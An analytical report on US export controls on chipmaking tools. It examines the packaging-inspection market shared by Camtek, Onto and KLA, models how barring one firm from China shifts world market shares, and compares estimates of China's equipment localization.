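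Onto is about twice Camtek's size, with revenue of $1,005 million in 2025, according to the filings database edgar.tools. Its Dragonfly machines inspect packaging wafers and measure bumps, but it also sells metrology tools for making transistors and lithography tools for packaging. iTiger's *Onto Innovation Q3 2025 Earnings Call Summary and Q&A Highlights* (2025) puts revenue from "specialty devices and advanced packaging" at $113 million, or 52% of the quarter's total. That figure overstates what Onto earns from packaging because it includes power semiconductors, the chips that control current in electric cars and similar equipment.

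Onto's customers include leading makers of AI memory. With its 2025 results, Onto Innovation announced an agreement worth an estimated $240 million or more to supply one HBM manufacturer with Dragonfly inspection and bump measurement through 2027. Onto Innovation's *Annual Report + 2026 Proxy* (2026) states that over 60% of the company's 2025 revenue directly supported AI chips. In the second quarter of 2026, total revenue rose 35% from a year earlier to $343 million, and Onto Innovation (2026) described its packaging sales as a record without giving a figure. Onto Innovation's *ONTO Q4 2025 Earnings Call* puts China's share of 2025 revenue at less than 3%, but that figure describes the business in tools for advanced transistors and memory, so it can't be applied to packaging, where Chinese plants face fewer restrictions.

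KLA is by far the largest of the three companies and the leader in process control overall. Its Kronos machines inspect packaging wafers, and its ICOS machines inspect and sort chips after cutting. One estimate puts its revenue from process control for packaging at about $635 million, which would make it the largest seller in this niche too.

Several smaller firms also compete. MarketPublishers' *Global Wafer Inspection and Metrology Systems for Advanced Packaging Market Research Report* names thirteen suppliers, including South Korea's Intekplus, Japan's Lasertec and France's UnitySC. Two others, Shenzhen Skyverse and Shanghai's Raintree Scientific Instruments, are Chinese. The list doesn't show how much each firm sells or whether its tools can handle HBM. Not all the suppliers are independent of each other. Taiwan's Chroma, also on the list, owns about 17% of Camtek, controls it jointly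 with the Israeli company Priortech, and has a licence to use Camtek's triangulation technology for one application.

### How large the market is

DIResearch's *Global Wafer Level Packaging Inspection Systems Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) puts the world market at $423 million in 2025, about 0.3% of all sales of chipmaking equipment. But dividing the estimate of $635 million for KLA alone by DIResearch's market total would give KLA an impossible share of 150%.

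GII Korea, which resells market research, lists another estimate, which puts advanced packaging inspection at $518 million in 2024, growing by 9.5% a year. That implies about $567 million for 2025, a third more than DIResearch's figure, although the two reports name almost the same sellers.

| Source of the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DIResearch | $423 million, 2025 | World sales of inspection systems for wafer-level packaging |
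| GII Korea | $518 million, 2024 | World sales of inspection systems for advanced packaging |
| Estimate for KLA | about $635 million | One firm's process control for packaging |
| iTiger, for Onto | $452 million a year, at the rate of the third quarter of 2025 | One firm's packaging, power and other specialty business, including lithography |
| Camtek | about $350 million, if the third-quarter split held for all of 2025 | One firm's high-performance computing and other packaging business |

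Much of the difference probably comes from scope. Process control includes metrology as well as inspection, though the distinction is unclear because DIResearch's description of the product also mentions metrology. Packaging also includes work on panels, on the boards beneath the chips and on chips after cutting, none of which is wafer-level inspection in the narrow sense. A company may also count service, or a tool designed for chip factories that a customer has installed in a packaging line. DIResearch also published its figure in June 2025, when half the year was still a forecast, and demand from AI has been strong since then.

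How dominant a firm looks depends on how the market is defined. Camtek's roughly $350 million would be more than 80% of DIResearch's market. If the total is the combined packaging revenue of Camtek, Onto and KLA in the table, Camtek has about 24%, Onto 32% and KLA 44%. These shares are rough, and including smaller firms' sales would lower all of them, but none can exceed 100% because the total includes each firm's revenue.

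National statistics don't isolate inspection tools for wafer-level packaging. CSET's category of advanced packaging tools consists of adapted fabrication tools, and TechInsights' *Strong Growth Ahead for Wafer Level Packaging Equipment Through 2026* (2025) groups inspection with such tools and with wafer bonders. A country's share of either category therefore depends largely on machines that don't do inspection. Figures for process control as a whole include inspection outside packaging, and Yole Group's *+15% in 2025* values all inspection and metrology at more than $18 billion. KLA's dominance of that larger market is weak evidence of who could replace it in measuring bumps.

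### Which sales to China need a licence

KLA and Onto need an American licence for only some sales to China. Under BIS's 2023 rule on chipmaking items, the end-use control on advanced chips excluded "back-end" steps, such as packaging and testing, that don't change a chip's technology level. A plant that only packages chips could therefore buy an unlisted inspection tool without triggering that control. A sale to a memory maker that stacks HBM on the same site as its advanced DRAM lines may trigger it.

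Whether KLA needs an export licence depends on the model of tool as well as the factory, because the December 2024 controls listed some packaging equipment. It also depends on the buyer, since some Entity List entries would require a licence for even the simplest machine.

American law can also apply to Camtek's tools, although the company builds them in Israel and Germany. Its annual report mentions three possible grounds: a US connection to its activities, US-origin parts above a set threshold, and production that relies on certain American technology, software or equipment. The December 2024 foreign direct product rule reaches further for the tool types it covers. An inspection system has so many electronics that it would almost certainly meet the rule's test of containing a US-origin chip. The rule exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, but not Israel.

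Israel has its own licensing system for goods with civilian and military uses. A 2006 order adopts the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries to which Israel doesn't belong. Camtek gives only American examples when it discusses trade restrictions, and it doesn't include export classifications in its product descriptions, so it's unclear whether any of its models needs an Israeli licence for China. But Camtek had $244 million of sales in China in 2025, so neither Israeli nor American rules can have closed the market to it.

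Camtek warns that American export controls could reduce its sales in China even where they don't apply to its products. If a Chinese chipmaker can't get the tools to fabricate advanced chips, it has fewer wafers to package and needs fewer machines to inspect them.

### Who could replace a restricted seller

Outside China, most buyers could probably replace any one of the three firms. In November 2025, Onto Innovation announced that two customers making HBM and one making AI processors had qualified its 3D bump measurement, which Camtek's machines also do. These customers would have at least one tested alternative if Camtek stopped supplying them. A Chinese buyer that lost both KLA and Onto might have only Camtek left among the large suppliers.

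Switching takes time even between established sellers. Onto was about to ship its new high-resolution Dragonfly in November 2025, and customers were still evaluating the machine when Onto announced its annual results early in 2026. Qualifying an inspection tool should still take less than the 18 to 24 months usual for an etch or deposition tool, because inspection doesn't alter the wafer. The plant can run the same wafers through the old and new machines and compare the lists of defects. Six months to a year is a plausible guess for a supplier the plant already knows, and an unfamiliar supplier would probably need longer.

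The customer also has to transfer years of settings and reference data. According to SemiAnalysis' *How Onto Innovation Is Gaining Market Share From KLA*, a chipmaker that has built its own measurement methods on one supplier's metrology machine in chip fabrication must revalidate and retest every use of the machine when replacing it. SemiAnalysis calls this "a horribly expensive task" and finds few shifts in share across inspection and metrology, despite several capable competitors. Packaging plants probably face a milder version of this problem.

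A rival also needs machines available to sell. Onto's backlog passed $1 billion for the first time in 2026, and Camtek had about $600 million of new orders by August. Final integration of Camtek's machines alone takes six to twelve weeks, and the company relies on single suppliers for some essential parts. Even if Camtek had a suitable tool and any necessary licence, a Chinese plant that lost KLA as a supplier this year would have to wait behind customers in Taiwan and South Korea.

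Chinese suppliers would be most useful for simpler work. Camtek describes its local competitors as smaller firms that sell cheaper tools for the low end of the market, though it has an interest in describing them that way. If it is right, a plant that packages ordinary phone chips could switch to one of them fairly soon, but an HBM maker with bumps 12 microns apart would have much more trouble.

### Has a restriction moved the shares?

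None of the company figures above shows that a restriction on one firm shifted market shares in this niche. Camtek's regional sales come closest to a test of that effect, because Camtek is the natural alternative for Chinese plants that can't buy American tools or no longer consider the supply reliable.

| Camtek's revenue, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 149.5 | 132.6 | 243.9 |
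| South Korea | 47.4 | 117.1 | 36.9 |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | 67.8 | 133.8 | 169.0 |
| United States | 41.1 | 29.3 | 28.8 |
| Europe | 9.5 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Total | 315.4 | 429.2 | 496.1 |

Camtek's sales in China rose 84% in 2025, the year after the United States extended its controls to more packaging equipment. Chinese plants may have switched from KLA and Onto to Camtek, or they may have built more packaging lines and bought more from every supplier. Telling which happened would require KLA's and Onto's packaging sales in China for the same years. If those sales fell while Camtek's rose, the plants probably switched suppliers.

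Even if Camtek did take orders from American firms in China, its global share barely rose. Sales outside China fell 15%, mostly because South Korean customers bought far less than in 2024. Total revenue rose just under 16%, while Yole Group estimates that the whole inspection and metrology market grew 15%. Camtek's share of that market was therefore almost unchanged at a little under 3%, but China's share of its revenue rose from 31% to 49%. Camtek's share of packaging inspection alone may have changed more, but no consistent data series for that market is available to check this.

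Onto did lose ground in 2025, though probably not because of export controls. Its revenue rose by only $18 million, while its sales of tools for advanced transistors and memory more than doubled. Those sales reached $54 million in the third quarter alone, so they must have grown by more than $18 million over the year, and revenue from the rest of the company, including packaging, must have fallen. The timing of new products is a simpler explanation. Camtek launched the Hawk in February 2025, while Onto's new Dragonfly didn't begin shipping until near the end of the year.

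The positions reversed in the first half of 2026, when Onto's revenue grew 22% from a year earlier, helped by an acquisition, and Camtek's grew 5%. By the third quarter Camtek was growing at 28%. Swings like these can come from a few customers' factory schedules. Castellano (2026), in *Semiconductor Metrology/Inspection Is Capturing the Economics of Advanced Packaging*, finds that packaging revenue is growing unevenly among process control suppliers, which differ in scale, products and exposure to packaging. SemiAnalysis attributes Onto's gains against KLA in chip fabrication to better modelling software and cheaper service contracts. The effect of an export control would be visible in the companies' total sales only if it were larger than these ordinary changes.

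## How barring one firm from one market changes global shares

When a government bars one toolmaker from selling to China, the effect on global market shares depends on four quantities: the firm's share of world sales, China's share of world demand, the fraction of the lost sales that rivals replace, and how the rivals divide those replacement sales. A short formula combines these quantities and shows why a fall in the firm's share is poor evidence that the control has hurt the buyer.

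### The share formula

Let *a* be the barred firm's share of world sales before the control, and *m* the restricted market's share of world demand. If the firm has the same market share there as elsewhere, it loses *m* × *a* of world sales. Rivals replace a fraction *r* of the lost sales, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A rival with an initial share *b* gets a fraction *d* of the replaced sales, and *d* adds up to 1 across all rivals.

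Sales that nobody replaces disappear, so the world market shrinks from 1 to

*T* = 1 − (1 − *r*) × *m* × *a*

Dividing each firm's new sales by *T* gives the new shares:

Barred firm: *a* × (1 − *m*) / *T*

Rival: (*b* + *d* × *r* × *m* × *a*) / *T*

In a hypothetical market, the world buys $1,000 million of a tool each year. Firm A sells $500 million, B $300 million and C $200 million. Chinese factories buy $350 million of the total, or 35%, which is close to China's actual share of world tool purchases. They buy $175 million from A, $105 million from B and $70 million from C. The US government then bars A from selling to China.

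If B and C replace all of the barred firm's lost sales and split them 3 to 2, B gains $105 million and C gains $70 million. If neither has a suitable tool, the $175 million of sales is lost. B's share then rises from 30% to 36.4%, although it sells no more than before, because the total market is smaller. The table also includes a case in which rivals replace half the lost sales, and one in which the government bars B as well and C cannot expand.

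| Invented case | World sales, $ million | A | B | C | Chinese purchases, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the control | 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 350 |
| A barred, rivals replace everything | 1,000 | 32.5% | 40.5% | 27% | 350 |
| A barred, rivals replace half | 912.5 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 25.8% | 262.5 |
| A barred, no replacement | 825 | 39.4% | 36.4% | 24.2% | 175 |
| A and B barred, no replacement | 720 | 45.1% | 27.1% | 27.8% | 70 |

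### Why a large share loss can mean a weak control

A's share falls by 17.5 points when the Chinese buyers lose nothing, by 10.6 points when they lose half their tools, and by 4.9 points when they lose four-fifths. A sells $325 million in each case, so the difference comes entirely from changes in other firms' sales. A government that wanted to limit Chinese chipmaking would prefer the bottom row, where A's share falls least.

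A monopolist is the extreme case. With *a* = 1 and no replacement, the formula gives (1 − *m*) / (1 − *m*), or 100%, whatever the size of the lost market. ASML would keep all of the EUV market however many Chinese orders it had to refuse, even though its revenue would be lower and the Chinese buyers would have no scanner.

Concentration figures can mislead in the same way. Under full replacement, the world HHI in the example falls from 3,800 to about 3,426, which looks like more competition. But within China it rises from 3,800 to 5,200, because Chinese factories now have two suppliers instead of three.

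*r* is also hard to estimate from real data because sales figures measure money rather than the working machines a factory needs. If the substitutes cost 30% less than A's tools and work equally well, rivals would replace all the machines but only 70% of the sales. If the substitutes are slower, the factory may have to buy more of them, and sales figures would then overstate how much of its lost capacity it has replaced.

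Firms also differ in how much they depend on China. Camtek made 49% of its 2025 sales there, so a complete ban would cost it about half its revenue. For such a firm, *m* should be the fraction of its own revenue that comes from the restricted market, both in the formula for its own share and in the lost sales *m* × *a*.

Export controls can also reduce sales that they don't forbid. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, matched US lists of restricted Chinese companies with data on who supplies whom. After a Chinese customer was listed, its American suppliers were more likely to drop other Chinese customers too, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. Chinese buyers may also switch suppliers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes a "design-out" of American toolmakers, in which Chinese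 fabs replace them with Chinese or third-country suppliers as US restrictions expand.

### When sellers and buyers swap partners

The formula assumes that A can't sell its China-bound machines to anyone else. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, drop that assumption. In their model of world trade, buyers spread the orders they can no longer place over their remaining suppliers, in proportion to what each sold them before. Sellers spread their unsold goods over their remaining customers in the same way. Bhattathiripad and Veetil call the part of the broken trade that is not replaced the "unrecovered share", which corresponds roughly to 1 − *r*. The 3-to-2 split in the invented example also follows this proportional rule, since B and C started with sales of 300 and 200.

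If every seller and buyer in the example found a new partner, A would sell all $500 million of its tools outside China. B would send $210 million of its $300 million to China, and C would send $140 million of its $200 million. The control would change who sells to whom, but world shares would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, and the Chinese factories would still get $350 million of tools.

But the same shares could result from a very effective control. Suppose customers elsewhere have been waiting for tools and buy the $175 million worth that A can no longer ship to China, while B and C have nothing suitable to offer Chinese buyers. World shares are again 50%, 30% and 20%, but the Chinese factories have lost half their supply. To distinguish the two cases, an analyst would need each firm's sales in China.

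Evidence from past controls suggests that sellers don't redirect their goods easily. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers' revenue fell, and that in the three years after a listing they didn't form new relationships with customers at home or in politically friendly countries. Revenue rose at foreign firms that already supplied the listed companies and weren't covered by the controls. But these results cover many industries, and most of the period was before the AI boom. A toolmaker with a long queue of orders in 2026 should find another buyer much sooner.

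### What past controls show about replacement

The best estimates of partial replacement come from a 2007 US rule that required licences for certain goods that could help China's military. The United States had planned to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. Imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, while imports from the whole world fell by 55.4%.

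Other foreign suppliers replaced at most about 38% of the lost trade (34.1 of 89.5 points), a figure that assumes all these goods originally came from the United States. Import data leave out purchases from Chinese firms, so total replacement may have been higher. The review kept products on the list partly because other countries didn't sell them, so they should be harder to replace than ordinary products.

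Replacement is harder to measure for chipmaking tools after 2022 because Chinese demand was growing so fast. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, estimate that equipment exports to China from other producing countries rose by 66.2% on average after the US controls, though the effect took about eight months to appear. But they find no statistically significant fall in American equipment exports, and China's total equipment imports nearly doubled in the year to December 2023. Much of the rivals' new business may therefore have come from additional demand, including stockpiling. Counting all of it as replacement would greatly overstate *r*.

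### From lost revenue to lost research

The formula compares two moments, but a lost sale can also affect the tools a firm offers years later. Toolmakers pay for research out of revenue. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* argues that lost sales raise a chip firm's cost per unit and leave it less money for investment and research. The firm's products then become less competitive, and it could lose more sales as a result.

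Suppose each firm in the invented market spends 15% of its sales on research. Before the control, A spends $75 million and B spends $45 million. If A is barred and other firms replace all of its lost sales, A's budget falls to about $49 million and B's rises to $61 million, so B outspends A. If no firm replaces those sales, A's budget falls by the same amount, but B's stays at $45 million and A remains ahead. A's technological lead is therefore most at risk when other firms fully replace its sales, which is also when the control deprives the buyer least.

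ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) applies this reasoning to the whole American semiconductor industry. ITIF is a Washington think tank that wants the government to keep such controls to a minimum. It models a sudden and complete break with China and estimates that American firms would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year and cut research by $14 billion, or 24%. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion, Chinese firms $9 billion and others $5 billion. The gains total $76 billion, so *r* is almost 1. That is a strong assumption for tools, since a chip buyer can often switch suppliers more easily than a fab can replace an etch machine. The scenario is also far more severe than the actual controls.

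Research spending hasn't fallen so far. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending at 30 large chip and equipment companies in the two years before and after each set of controls. Companies affected by the October 2022 controls increased it by 68%, and unaffected companies by 27%. This doesn't mean the controls encouraged research, because the affected companies sold advanced products for AI, and demand for these grew enormously in the same two years. They might have spent even more with full access to China.

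The AI boom is less likely to have distorted the study's comparison for 2019, when the United States restricted sales to Huawei. Companies affected by the restrictions and those unaffected both raised research spending by about 30%. But losing one customer, even a big one, is a much smaller shock than losing a country that buys a third of the world's chipmaking tools.

Strong demand elsewhere can prevent the cut in research. In the example, A would recover its original $500 million of sales, and its research budget, if demand outside China grew by 54%. But its share would not recover. If Chinese demand stayed at $350 million and B and C supplied all of it, A would hold 37% of a $1,350 million market. Real growth can be nearly this fast. Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026) puts Applied Materials' revenue for the quarter ending in October at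 $10.41 billion, 53% more than a year earlier.

Such growth may also mean that a toolmaker can sell everything it can build, so a ban on Chinese sales might cost it nothing. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) consider this objection for advanced chips in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*. They accept that losing a market may not reduce output while capacity is short, but argue that firms plan research and factories years ahead, based on the market size they expect. The argument applies at least as well to tools, which take years to develop. Bloomfield and Gordon propose that the government offset the loss with tax credits for research in the affected industries. That could protect A's research budget, but B would still have its new Chinese customers.

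### Whether the lost share comes back

Rivals, including China's own toolmakers, gain production experience along with revenue. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods raised their research spending by 49% in response to the 2007 rule. Their domestic suppliers of those goods filed more than four times as many patent applications in the restricted technologies as before, while their other patenting didn't rise significantly.

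Filing a patent application is much easier than building a machine that a fab will trust, and the 2007 rule covered many goods that are easier to make than a scanner. Some of the learning would also have happened without controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that China's campaign to build its own tool industry began before the modern restrictions and made the most progress in sectors that had no restrictions. A control adds to the learning only insofar as it brings rivals customers they would not otherwise have won.

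When the government lifts the control, A can compete for Chinese orders again, but factories there have already qualified other machines and trained their engineers on them. If A wins back half of what it lost, its share in the full-replacement example rises from 32.5% to 41.25%, compared with 50% originally. Chinese buyers may also want to keep a second source in case the control returns. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes Chinese companies buying domestic chips as a similar hedge, although government pressure and better products also contribute. A is most likely to recover if its tools are still clearly better or its older machines are still running in Chinese fabs.

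In the 1980s, American machine-tool companies faced tighter US export controls, strong Japanese competition and an expensive dollar. Opponents of controls often cite the industry as a warning. In a commentary on AI chips, the Center for European Policy Analysis argues that the controls drove these companies out of business and left the country dependent on foreign suppliers. The case is consistent with a permanent loss of share, but it doesn't establish how much of the loss the controls caused.

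### Formal models of power over a buyer

A separate body of economic theory covers how much one country can hurt another by withholding supplies. It goes back to Albert Hirschman's 1945 book on how Nazi Germany used trade to gain power over its neighbours. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains that Hirschman devised his concentration index to study this kind of power, and that economists only later applied it to firms.

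The same three economists set out their full model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). A powerful country, the "hegemon", demands something from a foreign firm or government and threatens to cut off supplies if it refuses. The target will comply only if meeting the demand would hurt it less than having to manage without the supplies. The hegemon's power over the target therefore depends on how much worse off the target would be without them.

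The target loses more when it has fewer alternatives. Let *ω* be the part of its foreign purchases of an input that the hegemon controls. Let *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measure how readily the target can replace one foreign supplier's product with another's; a higher *σ* means easier replacement. If the hegemon withdraws, the effective price of the foreign input rises by a factor of

*P* = (1 / (1 − *ω*)) ^ (1 / (*σ* − 1))

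*P* can rise even if no seller raises its price, because it measures how much more the target must spend to get the same use from the remaining suppliers.

To turn this into a loss of profit, the model also needs the input's part of the target's spending, *Ω*, and a parameter for returns to scale, *β*, which Clayton and colleagues set at 0.8. If the target has no domestic supplier, their formula reduces to

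Power = (*β* / (1 − *β*)) × *Ω* × ln *P*

The table applies it to a hypothetical input that makes up 1% of the target's spending. Clayton and colleagues use *σ* = 6 for ordinary goods. *σ* = 2 is an assumed value for an input that is hard to replace.

| Share controlled by the hegemon | Price factor, *σ* = 2 | Lost profit, *σ* = 2 | Price factor, *σ* = 6 | Lost profit, *σ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
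| 50% | 2 | 2.7% | 1.15 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 5 | 6.2% | 1.38 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 8.8% | 1.58 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 16.8% | 2.51 | 3.6% |

A hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of a market. When a supplier outside its reach grows from 1% of the market to 10%, the target's potential loss falls by nearly half. Growth from 10% to 20% reduces the loss much less. Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative with a 10% share is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. Their example is Russia, which developed its own payment system after 2014 and thereby weakened the financial sanctions that followed its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

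The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, matters as much as the share of the input a country controls. A country that controls 99% of an input with *σ* = 6 has less power than one that controls 80% of an input with *σ* = 2. A domestic supplier, which the shortened formula leaves out, reduces the loss further and caps it even if the hegemon controls every foreign source.

This helps explain why a government with a large share of a tool market may still want its allies' help. In dry etch, American firms hold 59% of the market, which gives a price factor of 2.4 if *σ* is 2 and Chinese toolmakers count as ordinary alternatives. American and Japanese firms together hold 88%, which raises the factor to 8.3. A government can also combine threats over several inputs, which *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) treats as a source of power in itself. A fab might find a substitute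 for one American tool, but it would have much more trouble if it lost its etch, deposition and inspection suppliers together.

Clayton and colleagues measure only the target's loss, while Bhattathiripad and Veetil also count the loss to the country that cuts the tie. They define economic power as the capacity to harm another country more than oneself. By that standard, the full-replacement case in the invented market is a failure, because A loses 35% of its sales and the Chinese buyers lose nothing.

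### Where tool markets break the assumptions

These models deal with broad categories such as manufacturing and finance, and several of their assumptions don't fit chipmaking tools well. Wilson Center researchers warned in 2024 that market shares had become a less reliable guide to coercive power, and that American controls risked relying on "mirage" chokepoints. But a tool may also give a government more power than the formula implies.

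One reason is that buyers need time to switch suppliers. Clayton and colleagues assume that the target can fully rearrange its purchases, so their measure describes the medium run. A fab that needs 18 to 24 months to qualify an etch tool cannot do this at first. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) therefore adds switching costs, qualification periods, inventories and the time to build new capacity to the factors that determine chokepoint power. A stockpile can offset the delay, since a fab that bought two years' worth of machines before the control may have a substitute ready by the time it needs one.

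The formula also treats substitution as a matter of degree, with a single elasticity for all of a buyer's needs. But an etch tool that works for most layers of a chip may be unable to make the hardest layer, however large its maker's share of the etch market. The loss also depends on *Ω*, so a cheap tool appears to give little power, even though a factory worth billions of dollars can stand idle without one. The model could represent this with a low elasticity between different inputs, but the published estimates use a moderate value for the whole economy.

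In the model, the hegemon makes a threat to obtain a concession, and trade continues if the target gives in. The controls on chipmaking tools, however, are mostly meant to stop China from having the tools at all. The formula can still indicate how much a cut-off would hurt, but there may be no concession that would restore supplies.

China's size is the biggest problem for the models. Clayton and colleagues assume the target is too small to affect world prices, so a supplier with 10% of the market could easily meet the target's demand. Chinese demand for tools is far too large for that. In the invented market, a supplier with 10% of world sales makes $100 million of tools a year. Even if it stopped selling to all other customers, it could meet only 29% of Chinese demand until it built more capacity.

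## What has happened to market shares since the controls began

Since 2019, Chinese toolmakers have raised their share of world sales in most kinds of fabrication tool, but hardly at all in lithography. American firms lost share in some of these segments and Japanese firms in others, but American firms gained by far the most in packaging tools. The largest foreign toolmakers still earn about a third of their revenue in China. Researchers mostly agree on these facts but disagree about how much of the change the export controls caused, because Chinese subsidies, stockpiling and the AI boom affected the same figures over this period.

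### Gains and losses by type of tool

CSET used TechInsights' sales data to calculate each country's world share from 2019 to 2024, and Dohmen and Feldgoise added figures for 2025. Changes are in percentage points.

| Type of tool | Change in China's share, 2019–2024 | China's share in 2025 | Other countries, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planarization | +8 | 12.6% | United States −7 |
| Etch and clean | +6 | 10.2% | In dry etch, every other country lost share; United States −4 |
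| Deposition | +6, from 2% to 7% (rounded) | 9.8% | Japan −5.5, United States steady |
| Lithography | about 0 | 0.2% | Netherlands +11, Japan down by about as much |
| Test | +5 | below 2024 | In linear and discrete testers, United States −10 |
| Advanced packaging | +4 | below 2024 | United States +28 |

China's share of the market for planarization tools rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 controls. The controls may have led Chinese fabs to turn away from Applied Materials, the American leader, as the timing suggests. But the Chinese toolmaker Hwatsing already had a usable machine by then, and a few large orders from new fabs could also explain the rise in such a small market. The United States put Hwatsing on the Entity List in December 2024, which made it harder for the company to buy American parts, but China's share rose again in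 2025.

Lam lost almost 13 points of the dry stripping market between 2019 and 2024, worth about $39 million a year at that market's 2024 size. American firms lost only four points in dry etch, but that market is much larger, and those points were worth about $740 million. Naura and AMEC took most of the Chinese gain in dry etch, with four to five points each.

In deposition, almost all of the share China gained came from Japan, although the American controls were the first and the strictest. American firms might have gained share without those controls, but there is no sign in the figures of a general move from American to Chinese deposition tools before 2025. Japan's loss of lithography share to the Netherlands had little to do with China. Most of it probably happened because chipmakers outside China were buying more of ASML's EUV scanners.

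China's largest share gain of 2025 was in ion implanters, where it gained 2.8 percentage points after five years of losing share. Its next largest was in deposition tools, at 2.4 points. Applied Materials leads the implanter market and is one of the two big American makers of deposition tools, so Chinese firms probably took some of this share from it. Its revenue fell 1.6% in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026), while Lam's rose 28.4% and ASML's 17.2%. Revenue at the Chinese firms in the comparison rose 30.5% on average.

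World tool sales grew 15% that year, so Lam gained share almost as fast as the average Chinese firm, while Applied lost share. Lam and Applied are both American and face the same export rules, so the difference between them must come from something else, such as their products or their customers outside China. That difference is nearly as large as the one between Applied and the Chinese firms. A change in one company's world share is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a control.

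### Why Chinese firms lost share in test and packaging

Dohmen and Feldgoise report that Chinese firms lost share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging equipment in 2025. They had been losing share in conventional packaging tools since 2019. But in test and advanced packaging, the loss reversed five years of gains, and it came just after the United States extended its controls to more packaging equipment. If controls quickly and reliably pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic tools, the Chinese share should have risen.

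A likely reason is that the market outside China grew fast. World sales of test equipment rose 55% in 2025 as the AI boom raised demand. If a Chinese firm with 10% of the test market had increased its sales by 30.5%, the average for Chinese toolmakers, its share would have fallen to 8.4%. This could have happened even if the firm had won every new order in China. Sales of packaging tools grew only 21%, so this explanation is weaker for them.

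The boom also helps explain why American firms gained 28 percentage points of market share in advanced packaging between 2019 and 2024, the largest gain by any country in any segment. By 2024 they held 65% of that market, compared with 15% for Japan and 7% for China. The leading buyers were in Taiwan and South Korea, where American toolmakers could sell freely.

### How much of its own equipment China makes

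Global market shares combine China with the rest of the world. The localization rate, which is the share of equipment in China supplied by Chinese toolmakers, covers China alone, but estimates for the same year differ depending on whether they count purchases or installed machines. Chinese toolmakers supplied about 23% of purchases in 2025 and 35% of installed machines, according to figures from the Chinese research firm JW Insights published in the Korean newspaper ETNews (Lee, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, "One in three machines in Chinese chip factories is 'made in China'").

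The lower rate is the share of Chinese firms' spending on new equipment that year that went to domestic tools. The higher one appears to count machines. Both can be right if Chinese tools are cheaper. If 35 of every 100 new machines are Chinese and account for 23% of spending, the average Chinese machine costs about 55% as much as the average foreign one. That is plausible because Chinese firms sell almost no scanners, the most expensive tools in a fab, and charge less for comparable machines.

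Stockpiling can also make the two measures differ, because a foreign machine that a fab buys and leaves in a warehouse counts as a purchase but not as an installation.

Sherri Wang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* that the share rose from about 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. These figures almost certainly refer to machines installed during each year, because fabs keep tools for many years and the Chinese share of all their machines can't change that quickly. If half the machines added in 2025 were Chinese, the total number of machines in Chinese fabs would have had to grow by two-thirds that year to lift the overall share from 25% to 35%.

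CSET's world shares provide a check. Chinese toolmakers export very little, so their share of world sales should roughly equal

China's share of world purchases × localization rate by value

Chinese factories made 36.5% of world chipmaking equipment purchases in 2025. If 23% of that spending went to Chinese toolmakers (the localization rate), they would have 8.4% of world sales. A rate of 35% would give them 12.8%, which is impossible on CSET's figures because it is higher than China's share in planarization, its strongest major category. Even 8.4% looks a little high. Lithography makes up about a fifth of the market and Chinese firms have almost none of it, so to reach 8.4% overall they would need about 10.5% of everything else, more than they hold in etch or deposition.

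CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive* nevertheless treats the 35% as a share of the domestic market and compares it with a government target of 30%. It also puts local firms' share of the Chinese market in etching and thin-film deposition at 40%. CSET's world shares imply a share by value closer to 27% or 28% in those segments, assuming China buys the same fraction of these tools as of all tools.

Estimates for 2023 differ even more. Gregory Allen of CSIS calculated that Chinese firms supplied 9.6% of the equipment customers in China bought that year, by value, and cited an estimate of 15% from Bernstein, an investment research firm. William Reinsch and colleagues, also at CSIS, gave a figure of 40%, up from 21% in 2022. They also cited an analysis by Huatai Securities in which local manufacturers won 47% of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders from January to August. Tenders may leave out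 the large direct purchases that fabs make from firms such as ASML.

The 40% estimate for 2023 and the 25% estimate for 2024 are comparable only if localization fell by 15 points in a year when Chinese toolmakers were growing quickly. Estimates by value put localization at 10% to 15% in 2023 and a little over 20% in 2025. That increase is much too fast to be explained by growth in China's share of world demand.

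### What foreign toolmakers still earn in China

China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's in its fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Tokyo Electron's finance chief expected China's share of the company's revenue to fall to around 35% the following year, Tom's Hardware reports. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA each earned more than 30% of their fiscal 2025 revenue in China. Their combined Chinese revenue was nearly $19 billion, according to index.vn, a Vietnamese site summarising a Nikkei Asia analysis.

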